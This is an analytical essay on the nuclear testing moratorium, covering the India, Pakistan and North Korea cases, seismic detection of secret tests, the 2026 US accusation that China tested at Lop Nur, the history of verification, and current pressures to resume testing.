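India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, then declared moratoriums that both have kept for 28 years without signing the CTBT. If the doubts about India's thermonuclear test are justified, India is the clearest case of a testing halt limiting a state's weapons, because it stopped before it could be sure of the design. It has still increased its stockpile to about 190 warheads and improved the missiles that carry them.

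Pakistan, by contrast, chose to develop a variety of short-range, low-yield weapons, the former head of its nuclear planning staff said in 2015. According to a semi-official history that Mian cites, Pakistan exploded five devices on 28 May 1998, with a total yield of about 40 kilotons, and a sixth two days later. The history describes the first five as boosted weapons, four of them with low yields. Pakistan has since built cruise missiles and a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres.

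Mian doubts that these missiles carry the devices Pakistan tested in 1998, because the missiles did not exist then. The cruise missiles are also much slimmer than Pakistan's ballistic missiles, which suggests a smaller warhead. Mian infers that Pakistan trusts new warheads that may differ significantly from those it tested. This is probably the best evidence in any country's record against a strict version of the constraint view, but it is indirect. Pakistan could have designed its later missiles around the low-yield devices it had already exploded, and it may have learned more from foreign help than from its own six tests. The example also does not show that Pakistan could build a thermonuclear weapon in the same way.

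North Korea is the only state to have tested since 1998, with six tests between 2006 and 2017. Some estimates put the first at about a kiloton, and the last was by far the largest. North Korea said the last device was a hydrogen bomb for its long-range missiles. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but the claim is not absurd, since China exploded a thermonuclear weapon within its first seven tests. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. Gebara (2026) testified to Congress that North Korea has a growing variety of missiles to carry them.

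North Korea, the only recent newcomer that kept testing, also has the most plausible recent claim to a new thermonuclear weapon. The comparison with India and Pakistan fits the view that stopping tests limits how sophisticated weapons can become, although three countries are too few to prove much.

The norm against testing is only one possible reason some states have stayed below the thermonuclear level. South Africa stopped at gun-type weapons in the 1980s, when it was free to test underground. Pakistan wanted low-yield weapons to use against an Indian army, a purpose for which a hydrogen bomb would not have helped. Israel reveals nothing about its weapons, so outsiders cannot be confident what level it has reached.

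Rivalry also accounts for some of the restraint usually credited to the norm. Pakistan has promised not to be the first in its region to resume testing, which implies it might follow India. Mian thinks Pakistan might never have tested if India had not gone first in 1998, because Pakistan already had a bomb that its air force considered usable. Each country therefore has a reason not to test that doesn't depend on world opinion. India's may be quite strong, since a new round of tests would help Pakistan improve its weapons too.

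### Weapons that nobody built

The strongest claims for a test ban concern what designers called third-generation weapons, which do not exist. American laboratories worked on these successors to fission and thermonuclear weapons in the 1980s. The weapons would have turned the energy of a nuclear explosion into a particular form, such as a beam, instead of a general blast. The best known was the X-ray laser, which was meant to shoot down missiles. Garwin concluded that such weapons could not be developed under a ban, because they would have to do everything an ordinary weapon does and also rely on physics that nobody has validated.

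The National Research Council, however, attributed the absence of advanced American weapons mainly to the lack of a military requirement. Its committee thought the Soviet Union had probably explored similar ideas. If so, both governments had already decided they could do without the weapons that the ban is credited with stopping.

The two explanations are compatible. The lack of a requirement explains why the United States did not build these weapons before 1992, and the halt in testing would make them harder to build if the government changed its mind, as governments sometimes do. In 2014 John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, reportedly urged the laboratories to build prototypes of several new weapons, including one that would destroy an enemy's communications with an electromagnetic pulse. The National Research Council listed electromagnetic pulse weapons among the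 advanced concepts that a state could pursue with tests above ten kilotons.

Military requirements may also depend on testing. Mian quotes Herbert York, Livermore's first director, as saying that in the years after 1946, weapon scientists wanted to try new designs but the armed forces had trouble imagining what they would do with them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that new American weapons usually began as ideas in the laboratories, which then looked for supporters in the military and Congress. The Soviet Union more often responded to what the Americans had done. If this is right, a halt in testing also reduces demand for new weapons, because laboratories will find it harder to persuade generals to ask for weapons they can't demonstrate, and rivals will have less to copy.

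The ban therefore affected third-generation weapons more than the committee's remark suggests, though nobody can measure by how much. The effect would be greatest in the United States, where the pressure came from the laboratories.

Garwin considered whether the laser fusion experiments that the treaty permits could offer a way around the ban. He did not think they could lead to a weapon, because even a fusion explosion equal to ten tons of ordinary explosive would have no military use if it needed a laser the size of a football field. Nearly thirty years later, no state is openly developing such a weapon.

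### The end of the Cold War as a rival explanation

It is hard to credit the halt with slowing weapons development, mainly because both may have had the same cause. The Congressional Research Service notes that the end of the Cold War reduced the need for better warheads and increased the pressure for a complete test ban. The United States and Russia also cut their arsenals and spent less on them. Even if testing had stayed legal, they would probably have developed fewer new designs in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Counting warheads before and after 1992 therefore exaggerates what the halt achieved.

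It would be the opposite mistake to treat the new warheads built since 1992 as proof that states do not need tests, as a supporter of the substitution view might. No one knows what the same laboratories would have built if they had been able to test. France might have chosen lighter warheads with less margin for error, and China might have closed the remaining gap with the United States. India would probably have settled whether its thermonuclear design worked. These weapons would have been better than the ones that exist, but they do not appear in a list of current programmes.

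Secrecy makes the comparison even harder. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines, and governments often announce missile tests, but the inside of a warhead stays hidden. Most public judgements about whether a new warhead is close to a tested one therefore depend on what officials choose to reveal. American and French officials have reason to stress the link to past tests, because it reassures people that the weapons will work. Russian officials may prefer to call a modest change a new type, because it sounds more threatening.

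Low demand for new weapons can explain much of the American restraint after 1992, but it explains China's recent choices poorly. China has wanted a much larger and more varied force for several years and can afford it. Yet it appears to be expanding its force with warheads derived from its tests of the 1990s. The United States now wants new weapons too. If either country fields a warhead very different from any it has exploded, and does so without a new nuclear test, that will be strong evidence against Garwin's main claim.

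## Whether secret tests can be detected

The warheads built since the 1990s are evidence of what states can do without testing only if those states actually stopped testing. A government that tested in secret could develop new designs while its rivals kept to old ones, as the unequal-burden view predicts. The smallest explosions can escape notice, as critics of test bans have long argued, but a new strategic warhead would need explosions that are much harder to hide.

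### How instruments detect an underground explosion

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that sensitive stations can record thousands of kilometres away. Earthquakes also produce seismic waves, but usually in a different pattern. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze the rock as they travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other and produce relatively more shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. To tell explosions from earthquakes, analysts compare the two kinds of wave and work out the location and depth of the source.

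A large chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way as a nuclear one, so seismic waves cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas is better proof. Some of it, especially xenon, may seep up through cracks in the rock and drift to stations that sample the air, although a well-contained test may release too little to detect. Satellites can photograph drilling and new tunnels, and intelligence agencies may learn of a test from intercepted messages or informers. As the National Academy of Sciences pointed out, a state that wants to hide a test has to keep every physical signal low enough to escape notice. It also has to hide its preparations.

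The CTBT created the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, and an organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, to run it. In February 2026, the system had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to CTBTO (2026). It uses seismic stations, air samplers, and sensors for sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere. The network detected all six North Korean tests, according to an earlier statement from CTBTO (2026).

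The United States has its own detection system, which is more sensitive than the international network at places it watches closely. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, cooperation with Norway had lowered the detection limit to between 5 and 15 tons by 2012. The international network provides data that do not come from the accuser, so governments without spy satellites can check an American or Russian claim for themselves. But the treaty's strongest tool, inspection of a suspicious site, will be available only if the treaty enters into force.

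### What a cheat could hope to hide

Seismologists describe the strength of a signal by its magnitude, a scale on which each whole step means ten times as much ground motion. For an explosion in stable hard rock, the National Research Council uses this formula:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For 90 tons, or 0.09 kilotons, the logarithm is about −1.05 and the magnitude about 3.4. The committee calculated that the main seismic stations working in 2007 would detect an event of that magnitude 90 per cent of the time in Asia, Europe and North Africa. Where the rock carries waves less well, the first number in the formula falls to 4.05, and an explosion of about 220 tons produces the same magnitude.

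A secret test of 90 tons would have a 90 per cent chance of being detected. To have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection, a country would have to cut the yield to about 35 tons. Regional stations, which are within about 1,600 kilometres of the explosion, lower both yields further.

| Yield in stable hard rock | Magnitude | Chance of seismic detection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tons | 2.2 | About 10 per cent, with regional stations |
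| 20 tons | 2.8 | About 90 per cent, with regional stations |
| 35 tons | 3.0 | About 10 per cent, with the international network alone |
| 90 tons | 3.4 | About 90 per cent, with the international network alone |

A state that tests more than once is more likely to be caught. The committee's estimate of a 73 per cent chance of hiding three tests assumes a 90 per cent chance of hiding each one, which means explosions of only about 35 tons. At 90 tons, the chance of escaping detection is 10 per cent for one test and 1 per cent for two.

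This calculation treats each test as independent, which is not quite right. If a state escapes detection because the network is weak in one region, it may well escape there again. But a state that keeps using the same site makes its later tests easier to find, because once analysts have a recording of one explosion, they can search for others like it. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that standard software looks for a sudden jump in ground motion, while the newer method compares incoming signals with the recorded waveform of an earlier event nearby and can find signals about ten times weaker.

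Developing a new strategic warhead would be far harder to hide than a single small test, because even Russia or China would need several multi-kiloton explosions to trust a design outside their experience. By the committee's formula, a three-kiloton test has a seismic magnitude of about 4.9 and produces a signal more than thirty times as strong as a 90-ton test does.

A state could muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling, but the committee did not think this could credibly hide tests above about one kiloton. The largest recorded reduction in seismic signal, seventyfold, came from a 380-ton American test in salt, and the signals of larger explosions were reduced only ten- to twentyfold. Even with a twentyfold reduction, a three-kiloton test would register at about magnitude 3.6, which the network would detect more than 90% of the time.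 The chance of hiding three such tests would be less than one in a thousand.

The committee also found that disguising a test as a mine blast was less plausible than it had seemed in 2002. Mining companies set off their charges in a rapid sequence because this breaks rock better, and seismologists can tell such a sequence from a single large explosion.

The argument from repeated tests does not apply to a country that needs only one. A nuclear power might want to confirm that it had repaired a faulty warhead, and a newcomer might want to check its first implosion bomb. Either might accept the risk of a single test. The committee judged Russia and China the most capable of hiding a test, because they know the most about how tests behave underground. Even they would have to keep a muffled test in Eurasia below a kiloton to hold the risk of detection to 10 per cent.

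Kyl was right in 1999 that monitors could not reliably detect low-yield tests, but it did not follow that a country could evade the ban's main restriction by cheating. A rival could perhaps develop a small battlefield weapon in secret, but it could hardly develop a new thermonuclear weapon that way.

### Very small tests and the meaning of zero

The smallest nuclear tests, called hydronuclear tests, produce a self-sustaining chain reaction but release very little nuclear energy. The United States has historically applied the term to yields below the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT, while Russia has applied it to yields of up to 100 kilograms. The National Research Council calls such tests "essentially impossible to detect by any known remote techniques".

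Both countries once did not count these experiments as nuclear tests. During the testing halt of 1958 to 1961, American laboratories ran 46 to investigate safety problems in weapons already in production. President Eisenhower ruled that they were not weapon tests as long as none released more nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. The Soviet Union conducted about 90 up to 1990 and used them more regularly in weapons research. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed anything yielding less than one ton as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the official list of Soviet tests.

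Bailey and Scheber doubted in 2011 that Russia had given up this view when it accepted the CTBT. Later that year the State Department published a list of statements by the five recognised nuclear powers and concluded that all of them understood the treaty to forbid any nuclear yield. A group of senior figures convened by the treaty organisation said the same of all signatories (CTBTO, 2019).

Even the treaty's American critics now accept that the nuclear powers agreed to a zero-yield standard. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, acknowledged this in October 2026. Whether Russia and China comply is still disputed. The National Research Council said in 2012 that outsiders could not settle that question by physical means without access to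 the test sites.

How much this matters depends on what a state could learn from such tests. The committee could not identify "any significant advantage" from tests below one ton. Heads of the American laboratories told it they would rather spend the money on computer models and permitted experiments, even if they could hold such tests. Russia might gain a little more, because its designers have relied on them more heavily. A state new to nuclear weapons would use up plutonium or highly enriched uranium that it could otherwise put into bombs.

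A ban on all yields therefore cannot be fully verified, but most tests that escape verification at this level have little value for new designs. The more serious gap is between about one ton and a few hundred tons, where an experienced state could learn something useful about small fission weapons and, with muffling and luck, might avoid detection.

### The accusations against China and Russia

The United States has accused both countries of testing in this range or below it. In 2019 it assessed that Russia had conducted secret tests, but other experts disputed this. That year it also expressed concern about Chinese activities at Lop Nur, China's former test site, but did not allege a violation.

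The United States went further on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, its under-secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it by decoupling. He also said that China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty.

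Yeaw gave more details later that month. According to the VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, his evidence came from the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan, which had registered a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75 with the signature of a single blast. China called the allegation "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Russia has also denied testing.

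The CTBTO's data neither confirm the accusation nor rule it out. Its network detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. The CTBTO said that both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and that it could not assess their cause from these data alone. The locations it published for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, so the data do not firmly place either event at the test site.

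The National Research Council committee calculated that stations in a well-covered part of the world would pick up a signal from an explosion of 90 tons or more. The treaty organisation's 500-ton figure is much higher, but it seems to be a cautious threshold for recognising a possible nuclear test anywhere. Routine analysis also misses some of what the stations record. Kitov estimates that the organisation's reviewed catalogue for the region around Lop Nur is complete only above about magnitude 4, which corresponds to roughly 350 tons by the committee's formula.

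Kitov used waveform matching to re-search the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020. The official catalogue had one event in the area over those days, which he judged too strong to be the alleged test. His software found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry, and they came mainly from places already known for such activity. No analyst has reviewed these automatic results, but they show how common small events are in the region.

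Others who checked the claim were also unsure. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal with strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce. But the signal was weak and only one station recorded it well, and earthquakes can look similar under those conditions. NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, told NPR that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, looked for signs of a test in satellite photographs, but its *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports that they were inconclusive.

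The size of the test the United States alleges is unclear. By the committee's formula, an unmuffled explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 20 tons. American officials have spoken of 10 tons. But they also say that China used decoupling, and a 10-ton explosion muffled twentyfold would have had a magnitude of just over 1. The 10 tons may therefore be the apparent yield, in which case the true yield could have been a few hundred tons. That would fit DiNanno's remark about China's preparations.

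The public evidence is too weak to show that China broke the ban. The American government may have intelligence that it has not released, but it waited more than five years to accuse China and did so after President Trump had proposed new American tests. If the accusation is true, the test might help China with small fission weapons or warhead safety. One such test would not have given China a new strategic warhead, and a series of tests would have given analysts many more chances to find a clear signal.

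### How much certainty governments have demanded

Seismologists can estimate the chance of detecting a test of a given size, but seismology doesn't determine how high that chance needs to be. Governments have decided that according to how much they wanted a treaty.

In 1963, talks on a complete test ban deadlocked over whether to allow seven inspections a year on Soviet territory or only three. Mark Daley, who writes about what arms control can teach governments that want to monitor AI, notes in *Proving the Negative* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026) that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and the Soviet number also reflected how much spying Moscow feared from inspectors. Seven inspections would have given Washington a better chance than three of checking a suspicious tremor, but no seismic calculation showed that seven would be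 adequate and three useless. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on the number might not have saved the complete ban.

Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, which describes how both sides used real technical uncertainty to argue their case. On decoupling, for example, opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the gas and keep the work secret. The physics limited what each side could plausibly claim but did not settle the dispute.

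The dispute over the TTBT was more technical, because American analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic signals. Some tests in Kazakhstan seemed to reach about 300 kilotons, twice the legal limit. In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting for "path bias", the variation in how well rock in different places carries seismic waves. The correction brought the estimates down to the limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* described the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, and argued that within a year the Soviet Union was again testing at what looked like twice the limit.

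The correction had a sound physical basis, though its timing was politically convenient. Seismic waves lose less energy in the old, stable rock of eastern Kazakhstan than under the Nevada test site, where American scientists had most of their experience. The National Research Council's two formulas for small explosions reflect such differences and are 0.4 magnitude units apart, enough to change an estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5. An analyst who applied the wrong formula could easily mistake a legal explosion for a serious violation.

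President Reagan's government refused to ratify the treaty without better verification. In 1987, specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they proposed that each country explode a device at its own test site, where scientists from both sides would measure the yield. The experiment would show how accurate each side's methods were.

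In 1988, American and Soviet scientists used two nuclear explosions to compare ways of measuring yield. The first took place on 17 August in Nevada, where Soviet technicians had been working since April, and the second on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons for the Nevada test. The scientists compared distant seismic measurements with CORRTEX, an American method that measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried close to the explosion, which indicates the yield. In his statement on the second test, Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not intrude on secrets, and he urged Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

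The experiment led to a verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, found that the negotiations of those years also changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. After years of accusations, a measured explosion in Kazakhstan gave both sides a known yield to check seismic estimates against. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev had made the experiment possible, though, and the result came too late to matter much for Soviet testing, because the Soviet Union held its last test before the treaty took effect.

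The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that began meeting in Geneva in 1976, spent two decades developing and testing ways for countries to collect and share seismic data. When governments negotiated the CTBT in the 1990s, they could adopt a system that had already worked in trials. Daley sees this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but notes that long-established arms control institutions supported the group. The group's work did not settle how much certainty was enough, and in 1999 American senators still cited undetectable tests as a reason to reject the treaty.

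In October 2026 the American mission to the United Nations revived this argument, calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The treaty is unverifiable if verification means detecting every nuclear explosion, however small. But no monitoring system could meet that standard, and a test that escaped detection might have almost no military value.

On 1 May 2026 Britain, France and the United States proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on better ways to detect tests of any yield. In September the United States blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed exchanging test-site visits with China and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories,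 but Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. Visits would probably settle less than the 1988 joint experiment did. That experiment measured explosions of 100 kilotons or more, but the National Research Council warned that even permanent monitors at a test site might struggle to tell a hydronuclear test from a legal subcritical one.

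## Why the halt in testing has lasted and what threatens it

All five recognised nuclear powers conducted their last known nuclear tests before the CTBT opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty has never taken legal effect, yet North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

### A norm without a treaty in force

The treaty's negotiators listed 44 states by name and required all of them to ratify before it could take effect, which gives each one a veto. Richard Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, describes them as "nuclear-capable states". In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, and 188 have signed, but according to CTBTO (2026) nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. Lederer lists the nine states as the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but never ratified; India, Pakistan and North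 Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Seven of the nine states whose ratification is still missing have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified the treaty and not withdrawn their ratification.

| State | Tests, known or claimed | Last test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
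| United States | 1,030 | 1992 | Signed |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 715 | 1990 | Signed; withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | 1996 | Ratified |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed |
| India | 6 | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 6 | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 | Not signed |
| Israel | None confirmed | None confirmed | Signed |

Signing has some legal force. *Tried and tested*, a European Leadership Network paper by Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025), explains that under international law signatories are generally expected not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. This duty ends once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. Kimball reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration had declared it would not ask the Senate to approve ratification. The declaration makes the American obligation easier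 to dispute, though it does not renounce the country's signature.

In practice, the halt depends on national moratoria, which Weitz calls informal and unilateral but reciprocal. Each government made its own promise and can withdraw it, and each watches whether the others keep theirs. The moratoria have held well. There were 178 tests in 1962 alone, but Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the UN General Assembly in August 2026 that the world had seen fewer than 12 in three decades. He evidently counted each group of devices that India or Pakistan exploded together as one test.

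### Large test records

The leading powers stopped testing when another test was worth relatively little to them. The United States and the Soviet Union had conducted more than 1,700 tests between them, and the end of the Cold War had reduced their need for new warheads. The Soviet Union also lost its main test site when Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, closed in August 1991 after 456 tests.

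According to Hall's *30 years later* (2026), France and China strained the treaty negotiations by announcing that they needed more tests before stopping. Both used those tests to prepare newer warheads and signed the treaty once they had finished.

Later testers mostly fit the same pattern. Pakistan stopped after its 1998 series, and North Korea after exploding what it called a hydrogen bomb.

India's halt in testing is harder to explain this way, because doubts about its thermonuclear device have given its designers a good reason to test again. A large test record does not guarantee restraint either, because the superpowers kept testing for decades after they had reliable weapons. Their records meant they gave up little by stopping in the 1990s, but they still needed a reason to stop.

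### Money for the laboratories

The American weapons laboratories helped defeat President Carter's attempt at a complete test ban. The government later promised them the stockpile stewardship programme, and by 1999 their directors supported the CTBT.

Funding has continued to grow. The request for nuclear weapons activities in fiscal 2027 was 35 per cent more than Congress enacted in regular funding for the previous year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, requested $4.57 billion for research, technology and engineering, which includes design and certification work, subcritical experiments and studies of how plutonium ages.

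This money plausibly made a ban easier for the laboratories to accept, but the budget does not prove that it bought their support. The directors may have changed their minds because stewardship worked. The American budget also cannot explain why Russia, China or India has stopped testing.

The money could also threaten the halt in future. Some of it now pays for designing and prototyping new weapons, and a defence bill before Congress in 2026 would authorise up to two new or modified ones. If the laboratories produce designs they cannot certify from past tests, they may ask to resume explosive testing.

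### The political price of a test

Ajudeonu and colleagues argue that near-universal support for the test-ban treaty, together with its monitoring network, has made testing "politically costly and illegitimate". Testing is politically damaging largely because the ban is tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. When the NPT's members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, the deal included a commitment to negotiate a test ban. If a recognised nuclear power tested now, it would break its side of that deal and give other states a reason to question their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

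An American president who tried to resume testing would also face opposition at home. Jacky Rosen, a senator from Nevada, where the United States held most of its tests, has pressed one nominee after another to oppose new ones. Gabe Vasquez, a congressman from New Mexico, where the first nuclear explosion took place in July 1945, said in a statement that there was nothing responsible about "subjecting Americans to decades of debilitating health impacts". Tina Cordova, who founded a group for people exposed to fallout in New Mexico, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that five generations of her family had suffered from cancer.

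The political penalty for testing is hard to measure. The lack of tests can't show that the penalty is high, as supporters of the treaty argue, because the penalty is supposed to explain the lack of tests. The states that did test provide better evidence. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 and lifted most of them in 2001. The UN Security Council first punished North Korea for testing in 2006, and North Korea then tested five more times. The penalty seems high enough to deter a government that has little to gain from a test, but it has not stopped one that badly wanted a nuclear arsenal.

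### Who would gain from new tests

The United States has tested about 23 times as often as China and more than 170 times as often as North Korea. Many specialists, including those whom Losey consulted, conclude that the United States would lose from a general return to testing. They argue that a state learns less from each test than from the one before. Another American test would add little to an enormous collection of data, while North Korea's designers could learn a great deal from their seventh. If other countries tested in response to an American test, the United States would have helped its rivals.

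Ajudeonu and colleagues make this argument about newcomers in general. They expect Russia to gain as little as the United States, because both have large test records and advanced simulations.

The argument is stronger for North Korea and India than for China, which has less catching up to do than its 45 tests suggest. Large enough tests could also give the United States wholly new kinds of weapons, so a halt favors the United States only as long as it does not need them.

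This reasoning explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint. If China has more to gain from tests, we would expect it to have resumed them first. It has not done so openly, perhaps because it expects that the United States would follow and that other governments would blame Beijing for starting. India has a similar reason for caution, since Pakistan might respond with its own tests. A state considering a test has to weigh what it would learn against what its rivals would learn, and most have found the trade unattractive.

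### From Russia's withdrawal to Trump's instruction

Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT in 2023. Its officials said they wanted to restore "strategic parity" with the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Russia remains a signatory, and its officials have repeatedly said they would be ready to test if the United States did. The revocation therefore changed little in practice, though it raised the number of required ratifications still missing from eight to nine.

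President Trump's announcement of 30 October 2025 was more alarming, partly because its meaning was unclear. He wrote that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", and that the process would begin immediately. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast from a few days later, the arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had also just announced tests of the Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon underwater vehicle, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. Trump might have meant that the United States should test its missiles, which it already did regularly.

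He soon made that reading less likely. In a television interview he said of other countries, "They test and we don't test", and named Russia and China, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The United States also voted against a General Assembly resolution supporting the CTBT for the first time, and was the only country to do so.

More than a year later, the United States has still not held an explosive nuclear test. In March 2026 DiNanno, of the State Department, told senators that the administration was still assessing how to carry out the order, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions (Navy Times, 2026). In September Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, although he believed the White House was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association,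 *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

Most visible American activity has concerned other countries' tests: the accusation against China, the chemical explosion that the NNSA (2026) set off in Nevada to improve detection, and the discussion of site visits with Beijing. Such work could help justify a resumption of testing by building a case that others cheat, or it could improve verification of the existing halt.

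The three largest nuclear powers have modernised their test sites. Ajudeonu and colleagues cite satellite photographs of construction at Lop Nur and reports of similar work in Russia and the United States. A government may do this only as insurance, but its rivals cannot be sure of that. They have some reason to worry, because the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing in 1961 after months of secret preparation.

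### The treaty's thirtieth year

After New START expired in February 2026, the Stimson Center described the testing moratorium as the only meaningful constraint left. The treaty's end does not clearly make tests more likely. A state that wants a stronger arsenal can now legally build more copies of warheads it has already tested, which is easier than developing new ones. But the United States and Russia also have fewer agreements to protect, and each may be more suspicious of the other.

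At the end of August the General Assembly met to mark the International Day against Nuclear Tests, which commemorates the closure of Semipalatinsk. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that one country's return to testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. Floyd predicted that it would lead to new, technologically advanced arsenals. Both appealed to the fear that one country's test would lead to others, which has helped to keep the moratoria in place.

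The treaty's thirtieth anniversary followed in September, with little to celebrate. The Russian government blamed the United States for keeping the treaty out of force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), which added that American policy had put the voluntary moratorium in doubt too. The European Union had urged the remaining states to ratify "without any preconditions or further delay". But diplomats were worried about paying for the monitoring network, as The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported. A shortage of money could do more immediate harm than the missing ratifications, since governments need the network to be confident that others are not testing.

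### The case for testing again

The traditional argument for new tests is that no one can be certain old warheads still work. Vice President JD Vance defended Trump's instruction on these grounds, saying that "sometimes you've got to test it" to make sure the arsenal works. He also said the government knew the weapons worked but had to keep on top of the matter over time. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, argued that nuclear conflict becomes less likely if a country knows what it has and makes sure it works properly. On this view, tests strengthen deterrence by removing doubt in Washington or in rival capitals.

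The officials responsible for the warheads have rejected the case for resuming explosive tests. Brandon Williams told senators in April 2025, before he became head of the NNSA, that he would not recommend them, according to Sen. Jacky Rosen's *ICYMI* (2025). David Beck, whom Trump nominated to run the agency's defence programmes, said that October that there was no current technical need for them (ExchangeMonitor, *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing*, 2025). In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of American nuclear forces, endorsed the latest official finding that the arsenal was reliable without tests.

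Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May that the laboratory directors and Correll's command had again certified the stockpile. Williams added that his agency carried out "more than a thousand" non-explosive tests, TASS reported. These officials serve a president who has called for tests, so they have little reason to exaggerate the case against testing. Their assurances about reliability are convincing for the warheads now in service, but they don't establish what the laboratories would need for a substantially new design.

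Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, has a different argument for testing. He wants tests that would show how well modern technology can withstand a nuclear attack, according to *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026), published on 20 November. One concern is the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which can damage electronics. Certifying the warheads does not answer this argument, which is about their targets. Electronics have changed a great deal since 1992, so old test data may be a poor guide to how they would fare. But an explosion has to be high above the ground to produce a pulse over a wide area, and testing that directly would break both the moratorium and the 1963 treaty, which is in force and binds the United States.

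Trump argues that it is only fair for the United States to test if Russia and China do. In October, the Arms Control Association published Kimball's reply that "two nuclear wrongs don't make a right". The public evidence for Russian and Chinese tests is also weak, and matching explosions as small as those alleged would teach the United States little while giving both countries a public reason to hold larger ones.

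A president might still want a test to demonstrate resolve. Wright told the senators that "there may be other reasons" to hold one, besides reliability. Williams has become more guarded since his confirmation hearing. In January 2026 he said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president about testing (Salem 2026, *NNSA’s Williams*).

### A limit that cost the strongest states little

The halt has lasted mainly because the strongest states gave up little by stopping. They had already tested most of what they wanted, and the treaty still allowed them to maintain their warheads, adapt them and put them on better missiles. States that wanted tests more urgently, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, tested anyway.

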